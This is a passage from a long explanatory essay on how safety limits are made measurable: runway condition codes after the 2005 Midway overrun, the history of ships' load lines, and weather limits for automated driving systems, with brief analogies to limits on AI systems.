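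The friction readings were even more reassuring. The airport's tester gave average readings of 0.47 before the last ploughing, 0.67 just after it and 0.40 a few minutes after the accident, all "good" on ICAO's scale. But investigators calculated from the aircraft's flight data that its braking ability had been about five times worse than on a bare, dry runway.

After touchdown the captain had trouble deploying the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. Both pilots were using automatic brakes for the first time, and the captain said the brakes distracted him from trying the reversers again. The reversers reached full deployment after 18 seconds, compared with 4 seconds on the previous Southwest flights. The aircraft left the runway at about 50 knots, broke through the airport fence and hit a car on the road outside, killing a child.

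The NTSB named the late use of reverse thrust as the probable cause. In its simulations, maximum reverse thrust applied within two seconds of touchdown and kept on until the aircraft stopped would have left 271 feet of runway. However, the airline's routine procedure was to reduce reverse thrust from 80 knots, and a crew that followed it promptly would have stopped 1,351 feet beyond the end of the runway, farther than the 753 feet simulated for the actual landing. So the pilots' delay mattered, but the runway was too slippery for a routine landing, and neither the laptop nor the friction tester had shown this.

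The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA, objected that two crews with similar aircraft and the same runway could get opposite answers just because their airlines interpreted the reports differently. It asked for a minimum standard linking each kind of report to an aircraft's braking ability.

### A code from 0 to 6

The FAA's *Airport Operator TALPA FAQs* (2016) explains that an FAA committee of airlines, manufacturers, airports, dispatchers and regulators recommended that everyone use the same terms and the same table, the Runway Condition Assessment Matrix. American airports began using the matrix on 1 October 2016. ICAO's worldwide version is the Global Reporting Format. ICAO's working paper *Global Reporting Format (GRF)* gives November 2020 as the original starting date, but guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority of Moldova shows that the format applied from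 4 November 2021.

The table below simplifies ICAO's version. The inspector identifies what is on the runway and looks up the code, without measuring slipperiness.

| Code | What is on the runway | Expected braking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing (dry) | Normal for a dry runway |
| 5 | Frost, or up to 3 mm of water, slush or snow | Good |
| 4 | Compacted snow at −15 °C or colder | Good to medium |
| 3 | More than 3 mm of snow, snow on top of compacted snow, compacted snow above −15 °C, or a wet runway known to be slippery | Medium |
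| 2 | More than 3 mm of water or slush | Medium to poor |
| 1 | Ice | Poor |
| 0 | Wet ice, water on compacted snow, or snow on ice | Less than poor |

The inspector divides the runway into thirds and records the type, depth and coverage of the contamination in each. The American business aviation association, NBAA (2016), describes airport staff "going out there with a ruler". A third gets code 6 if contamination covers 25% of it or less. Otherwise the inspector takes the code from the table, where air temperature affects only the code for compacted snow.

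Next the inspector compares the code with other evidence, such as pilots' reports, friction readings and how the inspection vehicle brakes. If the runway seems more slippery than the code indicates, the inspector can lower the code. The inspector can raise only a code of 0 or 1, to no higher than 3, and needs friction readings to support the change. Friction testers are therefore still used, but they cannot set the code by themselves.

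The airport sends out the three codes and a description of the contamination. Pilots look up the landing distance for the code in the manufacturer's data and add a safety margin, commonly 15%. After landing, they report the braking using the words in the right-hand column, which now have written definitions. In the American version, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, "good" means that deceleration and steering are normal for the braking effort, and "nil" means that braking is minimal or absent or that steering is uncertain. "Medium" has replaced "fair", and an airport must close any surface with nil braking. Written definitions like these could also suit limits on AI systems.

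### Midway under the new table

Nobody graded Midway's runway this way in 2005, but the NTSB recorded enough to estimate the codes. At about 6.50 pm the airport reported up to 1/16 inch (1.6 millimetres) of wet snow over 90% of the runway. If the snow was evenly spread, the codes would have been 5/5/5, or "good" throughout, because it covered more than a quarter of the surface but was less than 3 millimetres deep. The temperature of about −3 °C would have made no difference.

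But it was still snowing, and an inch had fallen in the previous hour. At that rate, the snow would have passed 3 millimetres within about four minutes of the report, unless traffic or de-icing fluid removed it. The aircraft landed more than 20 minutes later. If an inspector had checked again just before the landing and found deeper snow, the codes would have been 3/3/3, or "medium".

Neither set of codes includes "poor", the rating that should have stopped the landing. It came from pilots who had already landed and found poor braking on the second half of the runway. Based on their reports, the airport could have lowered the last two thirds to code 1, giving 3/1/1. A crew that went by the lowest code would then have had to apply Southwest's 5-knot tailwind limit and divert. Here, the pilots' subjective judgement would have corrected a code based on careful measurement of depth.

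### How well the codes match the braking

Even supporters of the system accept that its codes can be wrong. ACI's *Global Reporting Format* (2021), a guide from the international association of airports, tells inspectors that a runway may be more or less slippery than its code indicates. Some contaminants, such as hail, are not in the table, so the inspector must describe them in a separate remark. The FAA lists friction values beside its codes but calls them approximate ranges for a "generic" tester.

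The Canadian readings of 0.16 to 0.76 also raise doubts about the codes. The NTSB used them to argue that friction testers can't predict how an aircraft will stop on thin, loose snow. But perhaps thin snow really is slippery on some days and not on others, in which case a table that always gives it code 5 hides the difference. The readings alone can't show which explanation is right. The Midway landing supports the second, since the aircraft's own data showed very poor braking on a runway that would have been code 5 based on the last published snow report. But that is only one landing, and the snow had probably become deeper since the report.

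The 25% rule has a similar weakness, because it doesn't account for where the contamination is. ICAO's circular, which used the same percentage to define a contaminated runway, warned that a smaller area of snow could matter far more if it lay where an aircraft was moving fastest.

Pilots' reports can correct such errors, and ACI describes them as an alert that conditions are getting worse or better. But the first report comes only after someone has landed, and a pilot who has just heard "medium" from the controller may tend to report "medium". The clearest benefit of the codes is consistency, because airlines no longer have to define words like "fair" themselves. When people disagree about a code, the question is now whether the snow was deeper than 3 millimetres, which someone can check with a ruler.

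Using landing aircraft to measure the runway's grip would be a better test. The NTSB had calculated Flight 1248's braking from its recorded data, and it recommended that the FAA find out whether airliners could do this routinely and pass the result to the next crew. The FAA had resisted a similar proposal in 1987, partly because it feared that such a system would encourage landings on very slippery runways. By January 2007, representatives of Boeing, the FAA, Southwest and its pilots' union agreed that the idea had technical merit. If a pilot brakes gently, however, the data show only that the runway had at least enough grip for that stop. The NTSB therefore suggested that pilots apply the wheel brakes for several seconds once the aircraft had slowed below 60 knots.

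## How did a ship's safe load become a painted line?

A load line is a mark on a ship's side that shows how deep the ship may lawfully float. Anyone on the quay can see that a ship is overloaded if the water covers the line. British law first required the mark in 1875 but let each shipowner decide where to put it. Parliament took that decision away from owners in 1890, after experts had agreed on tables that fixed the line's position.

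### Freeboard and reserve buoyancy

A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so every tonne of cargo makes it float lower. The height of the deck above the water is the **freeboard**. The watertight part of the hull above the waterline provides **reserve buoyancy**, the extra weight the ship can support before the deck goes under. A ship needs this reserve when waves break over it or water leaks in.

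A box-shaped hull 60 metres long, 9 metres wide and 6 metres deep, floating with 4.5 metres under water, has 1.5 metres of freeboard and about 830 tonnes of reserve buoyancy. Another 300 tonnes of coal would lower it by 54 centimetres, leaving less than a metre of freeboard and about 530 tonnes in reserve. In calm weather the ship would still arrive, and the owner would earn more from the voyage.

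Checking freeboard takes only a tape measure, but "seaworthy" also covers the strength of the hull, the state of the machinery and the way the crew has stowed the cargo. Most of this can't be seen from the quay. Loose grain, for example, settles in a rough sea and slides to one side, which can capsize a ship that left port at a sensible depth. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, William Rathbone, an MP for Liverpool, told the Commons in February 1876 that stowage mattered far more than the exact depth, except in cases of gross overloading.

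Sailors could go to prison for refusing to sail in ships they thought unsafe. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety* cites a prison inspector of the period who found that nine out of 12 prisoners in south-western English jails were sailors imprisoned for this.

Medieval Venice marked ships' sides with a cross, and officials removed cargo if the cross was too far underwater. In 1835 Lloyd's Register, a society that surveys and classifies ships, recommended three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold, so a ship with a 20-foot hold needed five feet. The rule's makers knew that it ignored the shape of the hull.

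### A mark wherever the owner liked

Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant, entered Parliament in 1868 and began campaigning against overloaded ships two years later. In his book *Our Seamen* (1873), he blamed rotten ships, corrupt owners and unsafe loading for deaths at sea. The book caused such an outcry that the government appointed a Royal Commission. Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, describes Plimsoll as careless with facts. For example, Plimsoll told the commission that there had been only three official inquiries into losses in 1869, when there had been 37. Glover is related to a shipowner who published a rebuttal of *Our Seamen*, but the commission itself made this correction.

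The commission declined to recommend a fixed line calculated from the depth of the hold, as the 1835 rule did. Its figures also didn't establish how many people had died in unseaworthy ships. According to Rathbone, 5,316 people had died in six years in ships whose cause of loss was known, only 163 of them in unseaworthy ships, but another 5,345 had died in ships that went missing.

In 1874 Plimsoll's bill for a load line set by the government failed by three votes. When the government dropped its own shipping bill the following summer, he shook his fist in the prime minister's face in the Commons. Within weeks Parliament passed a temporary Act that let the Board of Trade, the department responsible for shipping, detain unseaworthy ships. The Act also required owners to mark a load line, but let them choose where to put it. The load line requirement came from Charles Norwood, an MP and shipowner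 who had sued Plimsoll over the book and lost.

The 1876 Act made both measures permanent. Lifeboat Magazine's *The Merchant Shipping Act, 1876*, a summary from that year, gives the details. Before each voyage abroad, the owner had to mark both sides of the ship with a disc 12 inches across and an 18-inch horizontal line through its centre. The Act did not specify the disc's height. Its centre showed how deep, in salt water, the owner "intends to load the ship" on that voyage. The owner gave customs officers the distance from the disc to the deck in feet and inches, and the master copied it into the crew's agreement before any sailor signed. An owner who failed to mark the ship risked a penalty of up to £100.

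The Commons kept the word "intends" deliberately. Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the record for 27 April 1876, shows that Norwood proposed replacing it with "claims to be entitled with safety", and that the Commons refused. Under Norwood's wording, an owner who put the disc too high would have made a false claim about safety, whereas under the wording that became law he had only announced a plan, which could be dangerous without making the announcement false.

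Plimsoll asked that day for every owner's figure to go to the Board of Trade. He warned that even owners who never overloaded would mark the line high to keep their freedom, and that their agents in foreign ports would then fill the ship to the mark. Sir Charles Adderley, the Board's president, replied that people would assume the Board approved any figure it received without objecting, and that it couldn't survey thousands of ships. It also had no agreed rule for judging the figures. Lloyd's surveyors had one theory of the load line, Liverpool's had another, and the Board "no doubt" had a third. Plimsoll's amendment lost by 197 votes to 64.

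The Commons argued about which ships needed a mark. One member wanted to exempt "billyboys", coastal vessels with high ends and almost no freeboard in the middle. An opponent said that nobody could define a billyboy, and doubted that billyboys were ships, since people sometimes rowed them.

A popular story about how weak the law was, in which a load line ended up on a ship's funnel, is doubtful. Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line* attributes this to "one defiant master", the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Samuel Plimsoll* attributes it to several shipowners, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll line* qualifies the story with "apparently". None of the three names a ship, and a disc on the funnel would have broken the Act, which required it on the ship's sides.

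In the 1876 debate, Plimsoll said that some owners had put the line level with the deck "in derision". Adderley answered that he had visited many ports the previous autumn without seeing any such mark, and that his officers reported that marking was generally honest. However common this was, the Act did not forbid a line at deck level, which would have allowed a ship to sail with no freeboard.

### Did the owner's line save lives?

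Shipowners set their own load lines until the end of 1890, as developers of AI systems often still set their own limits. Those years are a poor test of self-set limits because nobody can isolate the effect of the line. Steamships were replacing sailing ships, and the Board of Trade was detaining overloaded vessels throughout.

Adderley claimed in April 1876 that the line had already led to lighter loading. He was defending his own policy with evidence from his own department, less than a year after the first Act. But according to Glover, the department's permanent secretary, Thomas Farrer, told a parliamentary committee in 1880 that he had never liked the owner's line and thought it should end.

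Deaths did not clearly fall after owners began to mark their ships. The Spectator's 1884 article *Mr. Chamberlain and the Shipowners* reported that more lives were lost in 1883 than in any earlier year except 1872, 1876 and 1881, so three of the four worst years came after marking began. But these are totals, and a larger fleet or a stormier year could raise them without any change in loading.

Lord Herschell, who presented the 1890 bill to the House of Lords, had more direct evidence. Hansard's *Second Reading* records him saying that 65 missing ships had been investigated and that overloading was found to explain 30 of the losses. He applied this 46% to the 944 people who had died in missing ships over eight years and estimated that overloading had caused 434 of the deaths, though he warned that the figure was not strictly accurate. The 65 cases may not have been typical, and a missing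 ship leaves little to examine. We also don't know how many ships sailed just as deep and arrived safely.

Herschell's count of 944 deaths in missing ships over eight years and Rathbone's of 5,345 over six probably cover different sets of ships, so the difference between them is weak evidence that the owner's line saved lives. If the counts were comparable, such deaths would have fallen from about 890 a year to 118, but total deaths in 1883 were close to a record.

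The Spectator also compared two groups of steamships over five years. Twelve companies that wholly or partly insured their own fleets lost one man in 840 through wrecks. The remaining steamships, most of them insured by others, lost one in 148. Both groups marked their ships under the same law, but an owner in the second group could profit from a wreck. One ship worth £6,000 was insured for £9,000. This suggests that an owner's financial stake mattered a great deal, whatever the line on the hull. However, the self-insured ships averaged 46 men each and the others 20, so the self-insured ships were probably larger and in different trades. The magazine, which was campaigning for a bill to reform insurance, did not mention this.

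The clearest evidence against the owner's line is that an owner could respect it and still have his ship detained. Herschell explained that the Board of Trade often disagreed with the owner's choice, so it could not promise to leave a ship alone just because it was loaded no deeper than its mark. By 1890 the chairman of the Peninsular and Oriental Company, a leading steamship operator, was among those who wanted an end to this conflict between owners' marks and the Board's judgment.

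### Tables for the depth

By 1882 Lloyd's Register had produced freeboard tables that took more account of hull shape than its 1835 rule did. Late in 1883 Joseph Chamberlain, then president of the Board of Trade, appointed a committee of experts under Sir Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the navy. Its members included shipowners and representatives of insurers. Chamberlain asked whether general rules could now prevent dangerous overloading "without unduly interfering with trade".

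In August 1885 the committee unanimously agreed that they could, and supplied tables for various types of ship. According to Maritime History of the Great Lakes, these were modified versions of the Lloyd's tables of 1882. The committee's members had agreed how much freeboard a sound ship of a given type and size should have, but they had not found a way to measure seaworthiness. Surveyors still had to judge the ship's quality and condition, the only matters left to their discretion.

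The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1890*, reprinted in the Hongkong Government Gazette, changed the wording so that the disc marked the greatest depth "to which it shall be lawful to load the ship". The disc's position had to follow the committee's tables, with any changes the Board of Trade approved. The owner could choose whether Lloyd's Register, another approved society or an officer of the Board certified the position, but all of them had to use the same tables. The Board's regulations took effect on 9 December 1890. Some histories give the date as 1894, when Parliament re-enacted the rule in a larger Act.

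Under that later Act, the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book), a ship loaded so that the centre of the disc was under salt water was explicitly "deemed to be an unsafe ship", which was sufficient cause to detain it. An inspector no longer had to show that the ship was likely to sink. In 1891, according to Hansard, the Board's president had said that evidence of overloading was harder to obtain for foreign ships than for British ones, because British ships carried the disc.

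### The shipowners' objections

Shipowners had fought a fixed line for years. Lifeboat Magazine reports that witnesses predicted ships would be built lighter and weaker and would move to foreign flags, while owners of small coasters said the law would send them to the workhouse. By 1890 most owners had accepted the idea, partly because they had helped to write the details. Hansard records a supporter of the bill telling the Commons that its amendments included every suggestion from the shipping companies.

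The Earl of Ravensworth still objected in the Lords that freeboard did not guarantee seaworthiness, because the ship's strength and the type and placing of its cargo mattered far more. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, speaking for the Board of Trade, fully agreed, but replied that an obviously overloaded ship was still dangerous and that officials should stop it if they could. On this defence, a ship floating with its line above the water has passed one test but may fail others.

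Many opponents feared that the line would weaken the owner's sense of responsibility. In 1876 Rathbone warned that a government mark would lead owners, insurers and sailors to relax their own checks. He quoted Plimsoll's admission that an owner who respected a properly fixed line should no longer be responsible for overloading. Herschell shared this worry at the time, but in 1890 he thought Parliament could safely take over this one decision, since Lloyd's Register itself believed that general rules would work.

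Ravensworth also expected owners to load every ship to the line because the law allowed it, and builders to produce long, deep, narrow hulls that had a plausible freeboard but would founder in heavy seas. He said earlier laws on measuring tonnage had already encouraged such ships. Herschell answered that Lloyd's Register would take the design into account and assign more freeboard. That safeguard depended on how well the surveyors understood new designs.

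Many Canadian ships were wooden and had a different shape from British iron ships, and Canadians doubted that British surveyors knew enough about such vessels to place the line fairly. The government added a clause that let a colony fix its own load lines, provided that it used the same principles and its rules were equally effective.

Some owners wanted a right of appeal to a separate committee. The Board's president declined, because owners could already choose who fixed the line and an appeal would give them a second tribunal if they disliked the result. Hansard shows that in return he offered to delay the start of the law from three months to six.

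The complaint about foreign competition lasted longer. A British ship could spend two years trading between foreign ports, limited by its load line, while foreign rivals could load as deeply as they liked. Parliament extended the requirement to foreign ships visiting British ports in 1906, and governments agreed on the first international load line convention in 1930.

Once tables set the position of the line, people argued about the tables. In *Altering Plimsoll's Mark Load Line*, Hopkins (1913) complained on behalf of a seamen's union that a 1906 revision had reduced the freeboard of British ships and caused deaths. He supported this with a list of lost ships, which cannot show that a few more inches of freeboard would have saved them.

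### A calendar in place of the sea

A ship needs more freeboard in rough water, but no inspector in port can measure the waves it will meet two weeks later. In 1876 the British government addressed this problem for timber stacked on deck, which made ships top-heavy. It proposed to penalise any ship arriving from North America with timber more than three feet above the deck if it had sailed between 1 October and 16 March. Fixed dates made the rule precise enough for foreign owners. The chancellor of the exchequer explained that they had to know exactly what the law prohibited, although officials could use some discretion with British ships.

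The modern mark uses the same approach. Under the International Convention on Load Lines of 1966, a surveyor first calculates the summer line from features such as the ship's length, type and superstructure. The other seasonal lines follow by simple rules. For seawater, they give these limits for a ship with a summer draught (the depth of hull under water) of 9.6 metres:

| Line | Rule | Greatest draught |
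|---|---|---|
| Tropical (T) | Summer draught plus one forty-eighth | 9.8 m |
| Summer (S) | Calculated for the individual ship | 9.6 m |
| Winter (W) | Summer draught minus one forty-eighth | 9.4 m |
| Winter North Atlantic (WNA) | 50 mm below the winter line, for ships up to 100 m long | 9.35 m, if it applies |

A ship with a summer draught of 9.6 metres has a winter limit one forty-eighth lower, a difference of 0.2 metres. If each centimetre of draught corresponds to 32 tonnes, the ship must carry 640 tonnes less in winter than in summer. A ship this deep is usually longer than 100 metres, so the winter North Atlantic line would rarely apply to it. A smaller ship with a summer draught of 6 metres would have a winter limit of 5.875 metres and a winter North Atlantic limit of 5.825 metres.

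The mark also includes lines for fresh water, which have a firmer physical basis. Seawater is about 2.5% denser than fresh water, so a ship floats deeper in a river and rises when it reaches the sea. If a ship weighs Δ tonnes and *T* tonnes sink it by one centimetre in seawater, it floats Δ/(40*T*) centimetres deeper in fresh water. For a ship of 24,000 tonnes with the same 32 tonnes per centimetre, this is about 19 centimetres. An officer can check the density of the water in the dock with a simple float.

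Which seasonal line applies depends on the ship's location and the date, whatever the state of the sea. The convention divides the oceans into zones on a chart and gives dates for the seasons, and the line for the zone and date must stay above water throughout the voyage. In a large northern part of the Atlantic, winter runs from 16 October to 15 April. If the example ship has a draught of 9.5 metres there, it is within its limit on 15 October and over it the next day, even if the sea has not changed.

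The zones are proxies for rough seas, and the convention gives the weather statistics behind them. In general, a summer zone is one where no more than 10% of winds reach gale force, 34 knots or more. For a tropical zone the figure is 1%, and tropical storms must also be rare. A ship loaded to its summer line may still meet a gale, and its master has to decide whether to sail. But an inspector can check whether the ship is within its declared limit with only a chart, a calendar and a view of the hull. A limit on where and on what dates an AI system may be used could be as easy to check.

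## How far can the weather limits of a driving system be measured?

Weather stations have long measured rainfall in millimetres per hour, but a limit such as "up to 10 mm/h" is an inexact guide to how well a car's radar will work. Two showers with the same rainfall rate can weaken the radar signal by very different amounts. Recent standards require developers to state how they measure each condition, but regulators still leave most of the choice of conditions and limits to the manufacturer.

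### What the standards require

The main British document is PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from BSI, the UK's national standards body. The international standard is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). Both divide the conditions in an ODD into scenery (such as roads and signs), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

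ISO 34503 requires whoever writes an operational design domain (ODD) to provide "the objective measurement for the attribute" for every condition, which would exclude phrases like "fair weather". The vehicle must also be able to compare the conditions around it with its ODD while driving, and to predict that it will leave the ODD early enough to react, so a quantity that only a laboratory can measure would make a poor limit.

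In both documents, a broad term includes everything under it unless the developer narrows it, so an ODD that simply allows rain also allows a cloudburst. In ISO's example, the ODD of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, has to specify that limit. In the dispute over "good visibility" described earlier, the developer could exclude failures afterwards by calling the visibility poor. Under this rule, a developer who leaves a term unqualified cannot narrow it afterwards to exclude failures.

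The standards don't set the limits. ISO leaves them to the manufacturer, who may, for example, allow "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall". Limits can also depend on each other, so a vehicle might be allowed 70 km/h on a dry road but only 40 km/h in rain. Neither document covers basic test procedures for the conditions or requirements for monitoring them.

BSI's specification describes the weather as follows:

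| Condition | Description |
|---|---|
| Wind | Average speed over a stated time, preferably 2 to 10 minutes, and the strongest 3-second gust |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour, with the time and area over which the rate applies |
| Snowfall | Light if a person can see more than 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog, dust and smoke | Type of particle, with optical range in metres where it is useful |
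| Light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, plus the sun's position and the cloud cover |

Snowfall is graded by visibility because, as BSI explains, a meaningful rate is difficult to define. The harm to a vehicle may depend more on how quickly snow builds up on its surfaces than on how much is falling. But the grade uses human eyesight as a proxy for sensor performance, and BSI warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. This excludes radar and most lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, usually infrared.

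Developers may present these limits as a table or as text. BSI notes that tables are easy to complete but can miss dependencies, such as a rule that the system may use motorways only when it isn't raining. Under China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025, which defines grades of visibility by numbers, the developer declares each item as allowed or not allowed. This makes it easy to compare two systems and to notice skipped items, but a list of separate answers needs something extra to cover combinations, such as a wet road at night.

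### Why a rainfall rate needs a time and an area

Whether a vehicle has exceeded its rainfall limit can depend on the time over which the rate is averaged. Suppose that 2 millimetres of rain fall in two minutes and the rest of the hour is dry. The average rate over the hour is 2 mm/h, which is light rain on BSI's optional scale. Over the two minutes it is 60 mm/h, which is violent rain on the same scale. A vehicle with a limit of 10 mm/h would be well inside its ODD by the hourly average, but at six times its limit by the two-minute average.

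Area matters in the same way. Weather radar reports an average for each square on a map. If a shower of 40 mm/h covers a tenth of a one-kilometre square and the rest is dry, the radar average is 4 mm/h, but a car under the shower is in rain ten times as heavy. A car moving at 60 km/h covers a kilometre every minute, so its one-minute average combines the rain along a kilometre of road, while a rain gauge's is for a single spot.

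BSI therefore requires developers to state both the time and the area. Its examples include the average that a meteorological rain gauge measures over a minute and the average in a radar square of a stated size. According to *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's weather service (the Met Office) and measurement institute (the National Physical Laboratory), ISO 34503 also treats a figure in mm/h as insufficient without the time and area.

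However, BSI doesn't set one time and area for all manufacturers. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the specification and both declare 10 mm/h, but mean different things. Aviation authorities avoided this problem with runway visual range by agreeing on where to measure it and what it should represent.

Even BSI's own sample ODD omits details that the specification requires. The sample comes from the Capri project, which tested automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allows rain "up to 10 mm/h" without giving the period or area over which to measure it, and wind "up to 15 m/s" without specifying whether this is an average or a gust. On a day with an average wind of 12 m/s and gusts of 18 m/s, the vehicles would be within the limit if it applies to the average, but outside it if it applies to gusts. The sample also allows snow and standing water on the ground in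 "small depths only", although a limit in millimetres could be checked with a ruler, as it is on runways.

### Cardington and the size of raindrops

Stating the time and area makes a rainfall rate unambiguous, but the rate may still be a poor guide to how well a sensor works. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory have studied this since 2020 in a government-funded project. For about two years, they ran a test site at Cardington in England, where they pointed many cameras, lidars and radars at targets with known properties, at various distances and directions. Weather instruments beside the sensors recorded drop size, precipitation type, light and how conditions varied across the site.

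One part of the work concerned **path loss**, the weakening of a radar signal as raindrops absorb and scatter it on its way to a target and back. Let *N*(*D*) be the number of drops of diameter *D* in a cubic metre of air, *v*(*D*) the speed at which they fall, and *Q*(*D*) the amount by which one such drop weakens the signal. Apart from constants that convert the units, the rainfall rate *R* and the path loss *A* are:

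*R* = (π/6) ∫ *D*³ *v*(*D*) *N*(*D*) *dD*

*A* = ∫ *Q*(*D*) *N*(*D*) *dD*

Rainfall rate and signal loss are both sums over all the drops, but they weight drop sizes differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large drop adds eight times as much to the rainfall rate as a small one but only four times as much to the signal loss. Eight small drops then add as much to the rainfall rate as one large drop but cause twice the signal loss.

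Engineers often avoid this difficulty with a formula that Marshall and Palmer published in 1948:

*N*(*D*) = 8,000 exp(−4.1 *R*^(−0.21) *D*)

The rainfall rate *R*, in mm/h, alone determines how many drops there are of each diameter *D*, in millimetres, and so gives a single value for the path loss. An ODD that describes rain only by its rate relies on this assumption or a similar one.

Real rain is more varied. The researchers calculated the path loss for radar at 77 GHz, a frequency many cars use, from drop sizes measured at Cardington and by a network of 14 instruments elsewhere in the UK. For the same rainfall rate, the calculated losses varied very widely around the value from the formula.

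None of the Cardington results was above the formula's value, unlike some from the wider network. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the higher losses come from rain that forms over mountains, which can't occur at Cardington because the land is flat. If they are right, a developer who tested a radar only at sites like Cardington could set the rain limit too high for hilly country.

The researchers calculated these losses rather than observing them on a radar. Their instruments measured only the drop sizes, and they worked out both the rainfall rate and the path loss from theory, treating the drops as spheres. They left out other effects of rain, including water on the radar's cover, reflections from wet surfaces and echoes from the rain itself. They also point out that the spread matters mainly near the edge of what the sensor can do, because a radar with plenty of signal to spare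 will detect the car ahead whatever the size of the drops. But an ODD limit is supposed to mark that edge, so the spread does the most harm to attempts to set one.

A developer could make the limit more accurate by adding drop size to the ODD, but then the vehicle, or someone advising it, would have to determine the drop size along the road. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory describe this compromise as unavoidable, because a list of conditions short enough for people to read and vehicles to check will always predict sensor performance less well than a longer one.

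### Three identical targets

Even a long list of weather conditions might not be enough to define a driving system's weather limits. On 20 October 2022, Cardington had torrential rain early in the morning, then moderate rain, and finally fog overnight. A lidar there faced three identical targets, 16, 53 and 69 metres away. At any given time, the weather was practically the same at all three.

According to the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, the same weather could strengthen the reflected lidar signal from one target while weakening it from another and leaving it unchanged for a third. The measured reflectivity also dropped at about 5 pm. The researchers think water had probably condensed on the lidar, the targets or both as they cooled in the evening.

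They conclude that a sensor's response can depend strongly on small details, such as the exact angle between the sensor and the target, and that water on the surfaces can add to these effects. An ODD could hardly list every such angle. Of the four ways to lack a metric, this is the one in which a number exists but does not predict performance, since everyone could agree on the rainfall rate that day and still not know how the lidar would respond.

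The example covers one day and three targets, so it can't show how often such differences occur. It also shows only how strong the lidar signal was, not whether a vehicle would be safe, since the vehicle may have a camera and a radar to rely on when that signal weakens. Cardington had a grass surface, so the researchers couldn't study spray or reflections from a wet road there, and they expected little snow. They were building a second site at Teddington, which has a road but is less likely to have fog, and were considering a third that could be moved. They doubt that any single site could fully test a sensor's response to the weather.

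### The limit is uncertain too

The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory argue that people usually allow for error in a weather reading but treat the limit as exact. If the same rainfall rate can degrade a sensor by very different amounts, then the rate at which the sensor stops working well enough is also uncertain. They compare the problem to driving on roads where some speed limit signs are missing. A more accurate speedometer is little help to a driver who doesn't know the limit.

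The effect is easy to calculate in a hypothetical case. Suppose that a vehicle measures 8 ± 2 mm/h of rain, and tests have put the limit of its sensors at 12 ± 3 mm/h. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and the two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The gap between the limit and the reading is then 4 mm/h, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. The vehicle is inside its limit if the true gap is above zero. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of this is:

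Φ(4 / 3.6) = Φ(1.11) = 0.87

If the limit were exactly 12, the probability of being within it would be Φ(4 / 2) = 0.98. Treating the limit as exact makes a 13% chance of being outside it look like 2%. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

| Case | Standard deviation of the gap | Probability of being inside |
|---|---|---|
| Limit treated as exact | 2.0 mm/h | 98% |
| Perfect rain gauge, uncertain limit | 3.0 mm/h | 91% |
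| Both uncertain | 3.6 mm/h | 87% |
| Both uncertain, gauge error halved | 3.2 mm/h | 90% |
| Both uncertain, error in the limit halved | 2.5 mm/h | 95% |

In this case, a developer should spend money on finding the limit before buying a better gauge, since even a perfect gauge gives only 91% confidence of being inside it. To be 98% sure, the vehicle would have to stop driving itself when its gauge showed about 4.8 mm/h. BSI's scale classes that as moderate rain and 8 mm/h as heavy, so an operator can lose many hours of use because the limit is uncertain.

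The 87% probability assumes that the two errors are independent. If the testers and the vehicle use the same type of gauge, and that type tends to read too high, both readings will be too high and part of the error will cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the probability rises to 93%. This is a practical reason to measure rain the same way during tests and on the road.

More testing can reduce the ±3, but probably not to zero. Part of it comes from ignorance about the sensor, and part from real variation between showers, which will remain as long as the ODD describes rain only by its rate. A developer can build a better sensor, which moves the limit further from common conditions, or study the main sources of uncertainty. The developer can also declare a lower limit than the tests suggest. In the example, declaring 6 mm/h instead of 12 would leave a margin of two standard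 deviations. The vehicle would still need a safe response to rain above this limit, and the operator would lose more hours of use.

### What European regulators ask for

The European Union has approved fully automated vehicles under its own rules since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, originally covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. It defines an ODD in almost the same words as SAE International. The manufacturer describes its system's ODD under a single entry on the application form, "Operational design domain/Boundary conditions". The regulation lists "heavy rain" among the conditions that can create a critical situation, but its definition doesn't include a rate.

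*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), official guidance from the Commission's research centre, explains that the manufacturer decides how to define the ODD and must justify the choice to the approval authority. Earlier guidance of the same title (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) lists PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 as possible ways to describe an ODD, but manufacturers don't have to use either. One applicant could therefore give a one-minute rainfall rate and another an hourly average.

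The manufacturer declares the system's boundaries and submits evidence, mostly from its own tests. The authority then chooses combinations of test conditions, such as speed and lane curvature, and must carry out or witness some physical tests because simulation alone isn't enough. For untested conditions that may occur within the ODD, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control.

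This last requirement matters most for weather, since an authority can't produce a mountain shower on the day of the test. It also gives manufacturers a reason to keep their claims narrow, because approval for all rain requires evidence covering the full range of rain conditions.

The vehicle must not create more risk than human-driven vehicles in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, as a possible benchmark. To show this with 95% confidence from test driving alone, a developer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which is roughly 3,400 years for a single vehicle. Only a small share of those hours would be in heavy rain. A regulator therefore probably could not verify a weather limit completely before vehicles go into service.

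### The United Nations rules of 2026

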